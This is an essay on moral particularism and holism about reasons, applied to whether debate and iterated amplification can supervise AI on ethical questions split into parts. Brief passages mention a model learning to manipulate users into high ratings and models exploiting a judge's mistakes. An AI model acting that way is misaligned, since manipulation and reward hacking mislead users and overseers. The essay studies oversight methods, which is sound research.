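# Moral particularism and the splitting of ethical questions in AI oversight

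## How debate and iterated amplification split a question

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to judge directly. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking copies of an AI system easier subquestions, and the system then learns from the combined answer. In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Both methods rely on decomposition, which means replacing a question with subquestions whose answers help to answer it. Some moral philosophers hold that how a consideration counts depends on the rest of the case. If they are right, a method that judges an ethical question in parts may reach the wrong answer.

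Suppose a patient at a clinic tests positive for a fatal inherited disease and asks the staff to tell nobody. The patient's sister, who may carry the same gene, is planning to have children. The clinic asks an AI system whether to tell her, and the system answers yes, with a page of explanation. Someone at the clinic then has to judge whether the answer is good.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give four reasons why a person may get such a question wrong without help. People are biased, and their quick judgments tend to override their slow ones (a doctor who sees the patient every week may hardly think about the sister). They lack knowledge, here of genetics and medical law, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. They have limited time and working memory. Finally, the correct answer may be local, as when communities differ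 on the fair sum to return to someone who trusted you with money. Irving and Askell still assume that a right answer exists, which is roughly the one the person would give if they corrected for bias, had all the relevant knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. The schemes aim at that answer, and the difficulty is to get near it with people who still have these limitations.

### Amplification

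A model in training needs some signal of how well it is doing. When people cannot judge the work, developers often use something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that optimizes hard for satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification as a way to build a better signal from judgments that people can make.

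A person, H, works with a model, X. H receives a question Q and thinks of a helpful subquestion, Q₁. A copy of X returns an answer, A₁. H reads A₁, asks Q₂, and continues for a fixed number of rounds, k, then writes an answer A to Q. The record of the session is the list (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). X trains on the pair (Q, A), so it learns to produce directly what H could reach only with assistance. Because a person's time is expensive, a second model, H′, learns from the records to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines sub-answers. H′ then takes H's place and generates the training data.

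At the start X answers at random. H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on the easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, X learns to copy those answers too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X comes to approximate a vast team of copies of H who consult one another. The finished model does not go through the subquestions when it answers. It may reach the answer by an entirely different route, and Christiano and colleagues allow that it may treat the problem holistically. But every answer it learned to match had been put together from parts by H or H's imitator.

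Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One task was to add up the values of a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks in it. The program fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, queries X for the total in each case, and adds the two totals. The combination rule, which turns sub-answers into an answer, is ordinary addition, and nobody could dispute it. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues note that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

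The paper's real-world example is a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. Waiting to see how each turns out would take about ten years per data point. H could instead ask copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, compare their total cost, and search each for risks. These questions split further. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders each design serves well or badly, on likely ridership, and on delays. Cost includes construction, which X might estimate from comparable projects, as well as maintenance, disruption and social consequences.

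H then has to use the sub-answers to make a choice, and can't do this just by adding them up. Christiano and colleagues write that combining them "requires making value judgments", for instance about how to compare different benefits and which kinds of risk to accept. They hope that X will pick up these value judgments as it learns to give good answers, and that X can eventually help with the weighing as well. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the sub-answers, and X has no separate definition to learn from. Some value judgments also come before the final step. The paper's outline includes an entry for how much we care about the present over the future, which falls under total cost, three levels down from the original question.

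The sub-answers only have to help a little, so the breakdown can be incomplete or inefficient. If ten copies working together do ten percent better than one copy alone, X can learn from their answers.

The set-up also covers questions that come with a long document, such as a hundred-page design. X reads the whole document, but H doesn't have to and can look at small pieces as needed, in the hope that the question will break down into smaller ones that depend on isolated facts. In the experiments, neither the program playing H nor H′ ever saw the whole context. At the clinic, the model might read the patient's entire file while the person who sets its training target reads a few replies about the file.

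### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems, called Alice and Bob in the paper's examples, receive the same question. Each states an answer, which may be the same, and they then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction along the lines of "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The systems learn by playing against each other repeatedly, as game-playing programs learned Go. After training, a system can give its opening answer without a debate. The method rests on the hypothesis that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

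The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. But Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Now Alaska looks right, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side resigns because it sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty doesn't end the game, since a judge who had forgotten about the passport would have felt certain after two statements.

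This exchange leaves out many considerations, such as Bali's beaches and the pleasant Alaskan summer. A full case for either destination would be a tree in which every argument branches into counterarguments and each of those into replies. The debate follows one path through the tree. Irving and Askell draw more of it, with branches for jet lag, the price of a faster passport and an awkwardly timed business call. On one branch, Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January, so Alaska loses on that branch too.

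The judge sees only one path, but if Alice is good at the game, she will have taken the path that gave her the best chance. If she loses on it, the judge can infer that she would have lost on the others. Similarly, a novice can learn something about which opening move was better by watching one game of Go between two strong players, even though the novice could not have assessed the move directly. The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If they cannot predict which arguments will win, they will miss important ones, and the judge can infer little about the other paths from the one they took.

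A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. If Alice and Bob had to answer everything the other said, the transcript would grow as big as the whole tree of arguments, and no judge could read it. When a single flaw is enough, Bob can attack the weakest step, and the debate stays short. The rule also helps Alice. As *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains, Bob was free to attack any step in her argument, so if he picks one and fails, the judge can conclude that he would have done no better elsewhere and accept the whole argument. A debater who changes the subject under attack loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

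Arithmetic shows the method at its best. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number x. Write π(x) for that count. Bob can ask her for π(x/2) as well, and then

π(x) = π(x/2) + (the number of primes between x/2 and x).

If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob identifies a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it in two, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Each wrong count can be traced to a smaller one in the same way, so Bob can expose any false total. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about n rounds, so a range of a billion takes about thirty. Apart from the one primality test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

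In ordinary arguments, however, several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, which shouldn't fail just because one of them is weak. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. Debaters could also summarize their evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, although they doubt that this gives the right result when considerations combine in more complex ways than addition. Judges may also have trouble following the rule. A judge who has heard a moving argument and a misleading one from the same debater may still believe the moving one after the misleading one has been refuted.

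A debater can also argue that the question has no confident answer. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge does not think is offset by an incomparable advantage of Alaska. This option matters because ethical questions often seem to have no confident answer. But Alice has to win the argument for it, because debate would be useless if a debater could always escape by pleading ignorance.

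The 2018 paper offered little evidence. A program that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels got 59.4 percent right. As the judge of a debate, it got 88.9 percent right when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the six pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. Irving and colleagues also tried debate informally with people, using photographs of cats and dogs, and remarked that one could believe in debate for cats and dogs and still be skeptical about complex moral questions. Neither experiment tested whether a judge who began with a mistaken moral sentiment would give it up.

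Results since then have been mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debates on science and technology raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but that weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Developers have also begun to train models by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that on mathematics problems this training made a model less likely to exploit its judge's mistakes, as long as they capped the length of the critic's statements.

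### Where the parts come back together

Debate and amplification both work on a tree of questions, with a hard question at the top and easy ones at the bottom. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes amplification as taking a local slice of the tree, one question with the subquestions just below it, and debate as taking a vertical path from top to bottom.

At the clinic, amplification would start with H asking how likely the sister is to carry the gene, what she could do with the information, what exactly the clinic promised the patient, and what the patient would suffer if the news got out. A separate copy of X answers each subquestion. H can let an early answer shape a later question, but only H decides, at the end, what the answers mean for the case as a whole. H has already made similar decisions at a lower level, because X learned to estimate the patient's suffering from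 answers that H had combined from smaller pieces. At every level, the person, or the model imitating the person, decides how to combine the parts.

In a debate, the judge never has to think of a subquestion. Alice says that the clinic should tell the sister, and Bob says that it should not, because the patient asked for secrecy. Alice replies that the patient signed a form allowing staff to warn relatives at serious risk. Bob says that the page with that clause was missing from the patient's copy. If the debate stops there, the judge has to decide whether the page was missing. Under the rules, whoever is right about the page wins the whole debate, including the question about the sister. The judge never has to list all the considerations on both sides and weigh them. If the weighing matters, one of the debaters has to make a claim about it that the other can dispute.

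Irving and colleagues see an advantage for debate here, because it can work even when no human could find the right subquestion. It can also be much shallower. Suppose a judge can reliably rank any two of 1,024 possible vacation destinations. A debate needs only two statements, because if Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win. Amplification would need a knockout tournament ten rounds deep. With ideal play, the two schemes can in theory settle the same very large class of problems. However, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few mistaken verdicts from the judge can lead to many more mistakes in what the debaters learn.

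### Reasons, verdicts and principles

Moral philosophers distinguish reasons from verdicts. A *reason* counts for or against an action without settling by itself what to do. The patient's request for secrecy is a reason against telling the sister, and the sister's plan to have children is a reason for telling her. Philosophers also call such reasons contributory or pro tanto. Väyrynen notes in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that they can stay in force when stronger ones outweigh them. For example, a clinic that rightly breaks a confidence may still owe the patient an apology. A *verdict* is a judgment of what is right, wrong or better, all things considered. In amplification, many of the sub-answers about the clinic would supply reasons, and H's final answer would be a verdict.

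*Holism about reasons* is the view that what is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. *Atomism about reasons* is the view that what is a reason in one case counts in the same direction in every case. An atomist can agree that stronger opposing reasons sometimes outweigh a reason.

Holism and atomism are claims about reasons, while particularism and generalism are claims about moral principles, such as "keep your promises". *Particularism* is a family of views that deny principles a fundamental role in moral truth, thought or guidance. According to Jonathan Dancy's entry *Moral Particularism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most far-reaching defensible version is perhaps one that allows that some moral principles may exist but denies that the rationality of moral thought depends on them. *Generalism* is a family of views that give principles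 such a role, though generalists agree on little else. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces generalism's two main traditions to Kant and to the British utilitarians.

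## The particularist case that a reason's weight depends on the whole situation

Modern particularists agree with W. D. Ross about verdicts but disagree with him about reasons. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) argued against the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose you have promised A a favour worth 1,000 units of good, but breaking the promise would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing. Everything else is equal. If only the total mattered, you ought to break the promise, and Ross doubts that anyone who thinks about the case will believe this. His opponents could reply that breaking a promise also weakens people's trust in promises, so keeping it produces more good overall. Ross answers that you can raise B's benefit until it just exceeds that loss too, and the promise still seems to bind. It seems to bind even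 if you and A are dying alone together, when nobody's future trust is at stake.

So several kinds of thing matter in their own right. Ross lists seven duties, though he doesn't claim the list is complete: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs one has done, to return services, to see that people get what they deserve, to do good to others, to improve oneself, and not to injure anyone. He calls these *prima facie* duties and apologizes for the phrase, because he means neither full duties nor mere first appearances. Each picks out a reason that counts in the same direction in every case.

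Ross holds that, to a mature mind, it is as evident as an axiom of arithmetic that keeping a promise counts in an act's favour, but whether the act is right overall is never more than a probable opinion. We study the situation as fully as we can until one duty seems more pressing than the others, and no principle lets us deduce that conclusion from the duties involved. Ross compares this to judging a poem, since a reader may recognize each of its beauties and defects and still be unable to deduce how beautiful the whole poem is.

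Ross also explains why ethics differs from geometry. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, whatever its size. No single feature of an act guarantees its rightness in this way, because an act nearly always has other features that count against it. Its rightness depends on "its whole nature". In a footnote he admits that this is overstated, since much of what an act brings about makes no difference to whether it is right. But he adds that nobody can dismiss any of it without considering it first.

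### Dancy and the funny remark

Jonathan Dancy agrees with Ross that many kinds of thing matter and that there is no formula for weighing them. But he denies that they always count, or always count the same way. This view is called holism about reasons, and Dancy's case for it begins with counterexamples to Ross's list. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he asks what happens to the duty to keep promises if you have promised not to keep your next three promises.

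Harvard University's *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a course handout on Dancy, collects more of his cases. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, his pleasure makes the act worse. A promise made under duress gives no reason to keep it. If the patient had obtained the clinic's promise of secrecy by threatening a nurse, then on Dancy's view that promise would give no reason against telling the sister, not even a weak one.

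The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate uses the example of a joke to introduce particularists' terms for the ways the rest of a case can affect a reason. The fact that a remark is funny is often a reason to make it, but only if the listeners are in a position to enjoy it, so their receptiveness is an *enabler*. If the remark would also be offensive, the offence may be a *disabler*, in which case the funniness is no reason at all to make the remark. A mood that has become too gloomy is an *intensifier*, because it makes the funniness a stronger reason than usual. An *attenuator*, such as the fact that half the listeners have heard the joke before, makes it a weaker one.

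Sometimes a remark's funniness counts against making it. A witness describing a fatal accident in court may think of a good line, but it would be wrong to say it because people would laugh.

Whether a reason is disabled or merely outweighed can change the verdict. Suppose the funniness counts 3 points in favour of speaking and the offence counts 5 points against (the numbers are only for illustration, and Dancy would not accept fixed ones). You should keep quiet whether the offence outweighs the funniness or disables it. Now suppose the host has also begged you to say something amusing, which adds another 3 points in favour. If the offence merely outweighs the funniness, the total is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, and you should speak. If the offence disables the funniness, the total is 0 + 3 − 5 = −2, and you should not. Someone who has listed every relevant fact, and judged correctly how much each usually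 counts, can still go wrong by treating a disabled reason as merely outweighed.

Dancy also insists that an enabler is not a further reason. The fact that nobody forced me to make a promise allows the promise to count as a reason for keeping it, but is not itself a reason to keep it. (Some generalists would rather include all such conditions in one long "whole reason".) But a fact can enable or disable one reason and also be a reason itself. The offensiveness of the joke stops the funniness from counting and is also a good reason to keep quiet.

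An opponent can dispute any of these examples, and a hedonist will say that the boy's pleasure counts in favour of squashing worms, like any other pleasure. Dancy therefore has a more general argument, which starts outside ethics. Normally, if something looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no reason to believe it is red. Art critics say similar things about their subject, where a metaphor that works in one poem is trite in another. Dancy thinks it would be very strange if moral reasons worked differently from other reasons, especially as nobody can say confidently which reasons are moral.

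Dancy's premise about belief is less secure than he supposes. According to Harvard University's handout, some epistemologists would say that the red appearance is still a reason to believe the object is red, and that knowing about the drug is a stronger reason against believing it. Others deny that appearances are the basic reasons for belief. It is also much harder to think of a drug, or anything else, that would reverse one's reasons for believing that 1 + 2 = 3.

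Dancy has a stronger argument when he asks how Ross could know that a reason always counts. Ross thinks that we first see that keeping a particular promise counts in its favour, and then recognize on reflection that keeping any promise does. But it is unclear what we could see in one case that would tell us about all the others. The usual answer is that a feature matters in a particular case if it would settle the question were it the only relevant feature. Dancy replies that every feature passes this test, since the only relevant feature is bound to settle the question. Imagining the feature entirely alone doesn't help either, because no act is kind and nothing else. He compares this to working out what a footballer contributed to a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the pitch.

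### From facts to reasons, and from reasons to verdicts

Dancy's position combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The Harvard handout separates them by distinguishing three levels of fact. The lowest level contains plain facts, such as that a nurse promised secrecy or that the sister wants children. The middle level contains the reasons these facts provide, and the highest contains the verdict.

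Dancy claims that no formula leads from the plain facts to the reasons, so you can't write down once and for all when a promise counts. He also claims that no formula leads from the reasons to the verdict. Even with a complete and correct list of what counts for and against telling the sister, you could not calculate whether to tell her. Ross accepted the claim about verdicts but rejected the one about reasons. One could also do the reverse, and let reasons vary from case to case while adding up whichever ones are present. Holism supports only the claim about reasons, and even there generalists reply that reasons could vary according to a rule. Selim Berker objects that someone who gives up both formulas no longer has a clear idea of what a reason is.

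*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) makes a separate argument against adding up features. It criticizes a popular method of testing whether a feature matters, which is to compare two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels had used this method on killing and letting die. In his example, Smith and Jones each set out to drown a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already drowning and stands and watches. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, in this case or any other.

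As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan thought that this inference depends on a hidden assumption: that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate effects, one for each feature. In symbols,

status = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is 1 if the act has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a fixed weight. Let f₁ stand for killing rather than letting die. Changing f₁ from 0 to 1 always changes the total by w₁, whatever the other features are. If the change makes no difference to Smith and Jones, w₁ must be zero, and killing is never worse. With an additive rule, one pair of cases is enough.

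But why should the rule be additive? Suppose instead that

status = r + f₁ × m

where r and m depend on the other features of the case. Killing now makes a difference of m, which may be zero for Smith and Jones and large for other people. Kagan also pointed out that one can find pairs of cases that suggest the opposite conclusion. Imagine two drivers, each rushing five injured people to hospital. One runs over a man who is lying in the road, and the other drives past a man who is bleeding to death beside it. Many people will think that the first driver acts much worse. If a single pair settled the matter, Rachels's pair would show that killing is no worse than letting die and this one would show that it is.

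Kagan's conclusion is more modest than Dancy's. Anyone who knew a formula that included multiplication could still use it to calculate verdicts. Kagan's argument undermines only the practice of measuring a feature's effect in one setting and assuming it has the same effect in every other.

The parallel idea about value is older. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that some things are *organic unities*, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives examples such as good ingredients that make a disgusting dish and average footballers who beat a team of brilliant soloists. For a moral example, Kant held that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. We might give a virtuous person's life 10 points if it is happy and 4 if it is not, and a vicious person's life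 −6 if happy and −2 if not. Happiness then adds 6 points to the first life and takes 4 from the second, so it has no single value that we could add in both cases.

Campbell Brown argues, however, that much of this dispute is about bookkeeping. The simplest definition of additivity sets the value of "X and Y" equal to the value of X plus the value of Y. That can't be right, because "X and X" is just X, so X would have to be worth twice as much as itself, and everything would be worth nothing. The mistake is to count twice whatever X and Y have in common. Brown's corrected definition is

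v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

and Kant's view is compatible with it. If X is "this person is virtuous" and Y is "this person is happy", the second term is the value of "this person is happy if virtuous". By choosing the parts carefully, one can make the values of the wholes come out additive almost every time. Additivity is a real constraint, Brown concludes, only where the parts could exist on their own, as a bicycle pedal can.

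Brown is right that we can't say whether value is additive until we specify the parts. But the repair includes virtue in the part that was supposed to be about happiness. Someone who tried to value happiness first, without knowing whose it was, still couldn't assign it a correct number.

### McDowell's good judge

If there is no formula for verdicts, particularists need another account of how people reach good ones. The best known is John McDowell's, which compares moral knowledge to perception. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and needs no further incentive to act on it. This takes more than responding to people's feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person, but the more important fact is that another person has a right to it. Someone who was gentle with everybody's feelings but didn't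 notice rights would often do wrong, so a kind person must also be sensitive to fairness. Since any of the things that virtuous people care about can turn up alongside any other, McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of one complex sensitivity rather than separate skills.

He describes how this sensitivity picks out the consideration that matters when several are present. If a friend is in trouble and there is also a party you would enjoy, either fact could move you to act. A good judge sees that the friend's trouble is what matters without consulting a ranking of concerns, because nobody could draw up such a ranking in advance for every situation.

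A good judge also doesn't always weigh one thing against another. Suppose that courage requires someone to stay in a dangerous place. On McDowell's reading of Aristotle, a brave person sees that the reasons for staying *silence* the danger, so that in this situation the risk is no reason to run, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Someone who is tempted to run but resists has self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue. Silencing is close to what Dancy calls disabling, but it emphasizes how a virtuous person sees the case. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) defends McDowell's account of moral reasons against the Kantian objection that it is incomplete without an appeal to pure practical reason.

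McDowell thinks that no set of rules can capture what a good moral judge knows. However subtle the rules, a case will sooner or later turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, even to the person who wrote them. People resist this, he suggests, because they assume that thinking consistently means following a rule that one could state. He answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2, writes the series correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that he is going on in the same way. Nothing in the pupil's earlier answers ruled out this continuation. Even in arithmetic we depend on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, so a moral judge who depends on one is not being irrational.

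On this view, people who disagree about a case can still reason with each other. You can describe the case so that someone notices what they had missed, or remind them of the point of a concept they are misapplying. McDowell counts such appeals as real arguments, though they don't compel agreement as a proof does. He adds that seeing a case correctly oneself can take a good deal of effort. Dancy thinks we can also learn from other cases. We learn from experience the range of differences that cruelty, for example, can make, much as English speakers learn the many uses of "and" without finding a single meaning behind them all. So if cruelty mattered in a previous case, that is a good reason to check whether it matters in this one.

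The comparison with perception is weak as an argument that there are no moral principles. Competent speakers can just hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. The comparison also has trouble with acts that nobody has performed yet. The clinic's staff have to know whether telling the sister would be right before anyone does it, when there is no act to perceive. McDowell's account does describe how someone might judge well without consciously applying principles. Generalists then have to explain why principles should be central to ethics.

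### Stronger and weaker versions

Particularists disagree about how far to reject moral principles. The boldest say that there are no true moral principles, or none without exceptions. Some extend this even to moral terms such as "cruel", so that an act's cruelty need not count against it. More cautious particularists say only that we have no good reason to believe in such principles.

A middle position comes from Richard Holton, one half of Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, a pair of companion papers. Holton accepts that there are true principles and denies that any finite set of them is enough. He distinguishes two statements:

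- There is a finite set of true principles from which, together with the plain facts, every true verdict follows.
- For every true verdict, there is a finite set of true principles from which, together with the plain facts, it follows.

Holton rejects the upper statement and accepts the lower, a position he calls *principled particularism*. The position has a precedent in arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic, although each truth follows from some finite set. Nobody infers from this that arithmetic is arbitrary or that children can't learn it.

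Particularists argue that further facts can always overturn a moral conclusion, whereas adding a premise to a valid deduction never makes it invalid. Holton reconciles the two by including the words "that's it" in every principle. An argument might then run: this act is a killing; if an act is a killing and that's it, you shouldn't do it; that's it; so you shouldn't do this. "That's it" means that no other true principle and fact supersede the ones mentioned. If the killing was in self-defence, the argument is still valid, but the premise "that's it" is false. (Holton also needs some way to keep people from padding principles with irrelevant facts, such as that grass is green, and admits that he has not worked out the details.) On this view principles can justify a verdict once you have it, but they are not much help in finding one, because you can't know beforehand which of them you will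 need. Holton also grants that nobody can ever be certain that "that's it" is true, since the facts and principles that might matter are endless.

Dancy later claimed that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, which could be true even if there are plenty of them. A practical version of particularism takes no position on whether principles exist, but advises people not to be guided by them. Dancy has some sympathy with this advice. He warns that someone who reasons "it mattered there, so it must matter here" will sometimes be wrong, and that principles can lead people to misread the case in front of them.

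### Do some reasons never change?

Roger Crisp thinks that Dancy's examples do not reach ultimate reasons. On his view, the fact that an act would be enjoyable, or illegal, is never the ultimate reason for or against it. If enjoyment counts in favour of one act and against another, that is because the first is prudent and the second is cruel. Prudence always counts in favour of an act and cruelty always counts against it, so the ultimate reasons do not vary. Crisp also finds it hard to believe that some reasons could ever vary, such as the reason against an act that it would cause suffering to a non-rational being. It matters that the being is non-rational, because Dancy once argued that if every right act grieved Satan, Satan's pain would be no reason against doing right. Satan's wickedness could explain why his pain doesn't count, but a dog can't be wicked, so that explanation doesn't apply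 to its pain.

Dancy replies that the moral weight of the virtues varies too. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow is considerate, but that does not make the act any better. A cruel reply may sometimes be what the situation calls for. Crisp could answer that even then, the reply would be better if it achieved the same thing without the cruelty, which suggests that the cruelty still counts against it.

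Garrett Cullity, Holton's companion author, has a better answer to the claim about ultimate reasons. He argues that a reason must be something that could move a rational person to act and that the person could cite to explain the act. Suppose I go to the pub because I will enjoy it. Perhaps I would stay at home if going were imprudent, but it doesn't follow that I go because it is prudent. Cullity compares this to a vineyard that loses grapes to birds. The birds might have left the grapes alone if the trees next to the vineyard had flowered before the harvest, but where those trees never flower so early, nobody would mention them to explain the damage. Similarly, the absence of something that would have disabled a reason is not usually part of the reason.

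That answer doesn't address the suffering animal, and Cullity partly agrees with Crisp here. He thinks it obvious that some reasons never change. In his example, making other people suffer for one's own enjoyment always counts against an act, even if the victim is a megalomaniac whom someone has to hurt to save the world. If Crisp or Cullity is right about even one such reason, holism is false in its most sweeping form, on which every reason could lapse or reverse in some possible case.

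Dancy can give up that form without much loss. He writes that any reasons that never vary will be invariant "because of their specific content", and not because they are reasons. So being a reason in one case still does not show that a consideration will be a reason in the next, and a person has to look at what the consideration is and at the situation around it. A few constant reasons would not provide a formula for verdicts either. Even if the pain of an injection always counts against giving it to a dog, whether a vet should give it depends on what is in the syringe.

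## The argument from holism against judging ethical questions in parts

Suppose the patient got the clinic's promise of secrecy by threatening a nurse. H, the person in iterated amplification who asks copies of the model X subquestions, asks one copy how strong a reason a promise of secrecy is to keep a secret. The copy answers that it is a strong reason, which is true of most such promises. On Dancy's view, this promise is no reason at all, so the copy's sensible answer will wrongly push the verdict toward secrecy.

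Nobody seems to have published the general argument behind this example in full. Philosophers have supplied the claims about reasons, and AI researchers have described how their methods split a question. Put together, they give the following reconstruction:

1. Whoever judges one part of a question does so without the whole case in view.
2. What a consideration counts for depends on the whole case.
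3. Nothing later in the process makes up for what that judgment left out.
4. So judgments about the parts can each look correct and still combine into a wrong verdict.

The inventors of the schemes more or less grant that people will judge parts without seeing the whole. In amplification, H may look at only small pieces of a long document. Christiano and colleagues also built X so that questions it answers together about one document cannot influence each other, because they "ought to be independent". The models can access the whole case, but the person whose judgment trains them may not see it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge could still do well, just as a novice can check that each move in a game of Go is legal and then count the score. But Irving and colleagues suspect that real people would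 make more mistakes this way.

Atomists, such as classical utilitarians, deny that what a consideration counts for depends on the whole case. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes classical utilitarians as counting every pleasure for an act and every pain against it, in proportion to its size, then adding and subtracting to reach a verdict. A utilitarian could therefore have a separate copy of X judge an act's effects on each person and add up the results. The argument from holism gives utilitarians no reason to worry about this, though the copies might misjudge the pleasures and pains.

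Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, reports that even holists now reject many of the early examples, and relies on partiality instead. Suppose you can save either your wife or two strangers. Most people think you may save your wife. It is more natural to say that your marriage makes her life count for more in your decision than to say that it is a separate reason, added to the value of her life. On the second view, you would have to think that you should let her die if only her life were at stake, and that losing the marriage as well tips the balance. Tucker finds this comically awkward. If the marriage does make her life count for more, a copy of X comparing one death with two, without knowing who was asking, would give an answer that is right for a bystander but wrong for you.

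The weakest premise is that nothing later makes up for the missing context. H reads all the sub-answers before deciding, and may notice that one doesn't apply.

### A promise made under threat

Ana has promised her cousin that she will drive a friend to the airport at four in the morning. Say that the promise counts +3 for going, the friend's benefit +2, and the cost to Ana −4. The sum is 3 + 2 − 4 = +1, so she should go. But if her cousin extracted the promise by threats, it counts 0. The sum is then 0 + 2 − 4 = −2, and she should stay in bed. (Assume that her cousin can no longer carry out the threats, so they give her no separate reason to go.)

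Could Ana keep adding fixed weights if she gave the threats a weight too? Let P be 1 if she promised and 0 if she didn't, and let T be 1 if her cousin threatened her and 0 if not. With weights p and t, the formula would be

total = −2 + pP + tT

where −2 is the friend's benefit minus the cost to Ana. The promise and the threats can combine in four ways:

| Did Ana promise? | Did her cousin threaten her? | Correct total |
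|---|---|---|
| No | No | −2 |
| Yes | No | +1 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| Yes | Yes | −2 |

A free promise raises the total from −2 to +1, so p must be 3. Threats that produce no promise leave the total at −2, so t must be 0. But then a promise under threat comes out at −2 + 3 + 0 = +1, when the correct total is −2. No other pair of weights works either, because the promise has to add 3 when there are no threats and nothing when there are, and a fixed weight can't do both. One extra term solves the problem:

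total = −2 + 3P − 3PT

PT equals 1 only if Ana promised and her cousin threatened her. Statisticians call a term like this an *interaction*.

The mistake is harder to spot if the formula has to match only the verdicts, not the totals. With p = 3 and t = −3, the totals are −2, +1, −5 and −2, so Ana would go in exactly the case where she should. But these weights treat the threats as a reason against going that cancels the promise. Now raise the friend's benefit to 5, and suppose the cousin made threats but got no promise. The correct total is 5 − 4 = +1, so Ana should go, but the formula gives 5 − 4 − 3 = −2.

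She could try other weights, but none gives the right verdict in every case if the friend's benefit may be 2, 3 or 5. With a benefit of 2, Ana should go if the promise was made freely, so p must be more than 2. With a benefit of 5, she should go even if there are threats and no promise, so t must be more than −1. Therefore p and t must add up to more than 1. But with a benefit of 3, Ana should stay at home if the promise was made under threat, so p and t must add up to less than 1.

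### Where the errors can enter

H might choose the wrong subquestions, either by failing to ask how Ana's cousin got the promise or by asking about the wrong features. Tucker discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run. Together they are a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain cools you down. If H asks about the heat and the rain separately and adds the answers, the run will seem worse than it would be. Tucker points out that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, so the better question is how miserable the run would be. Tucker also warns against counting the same thing twice, for instance by treating an act's causing pain and its causing severe pain as separate reasons. Good subquestions can therefore remove an apparent interaction, but H has to know a fair amount about the case to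 choose them.

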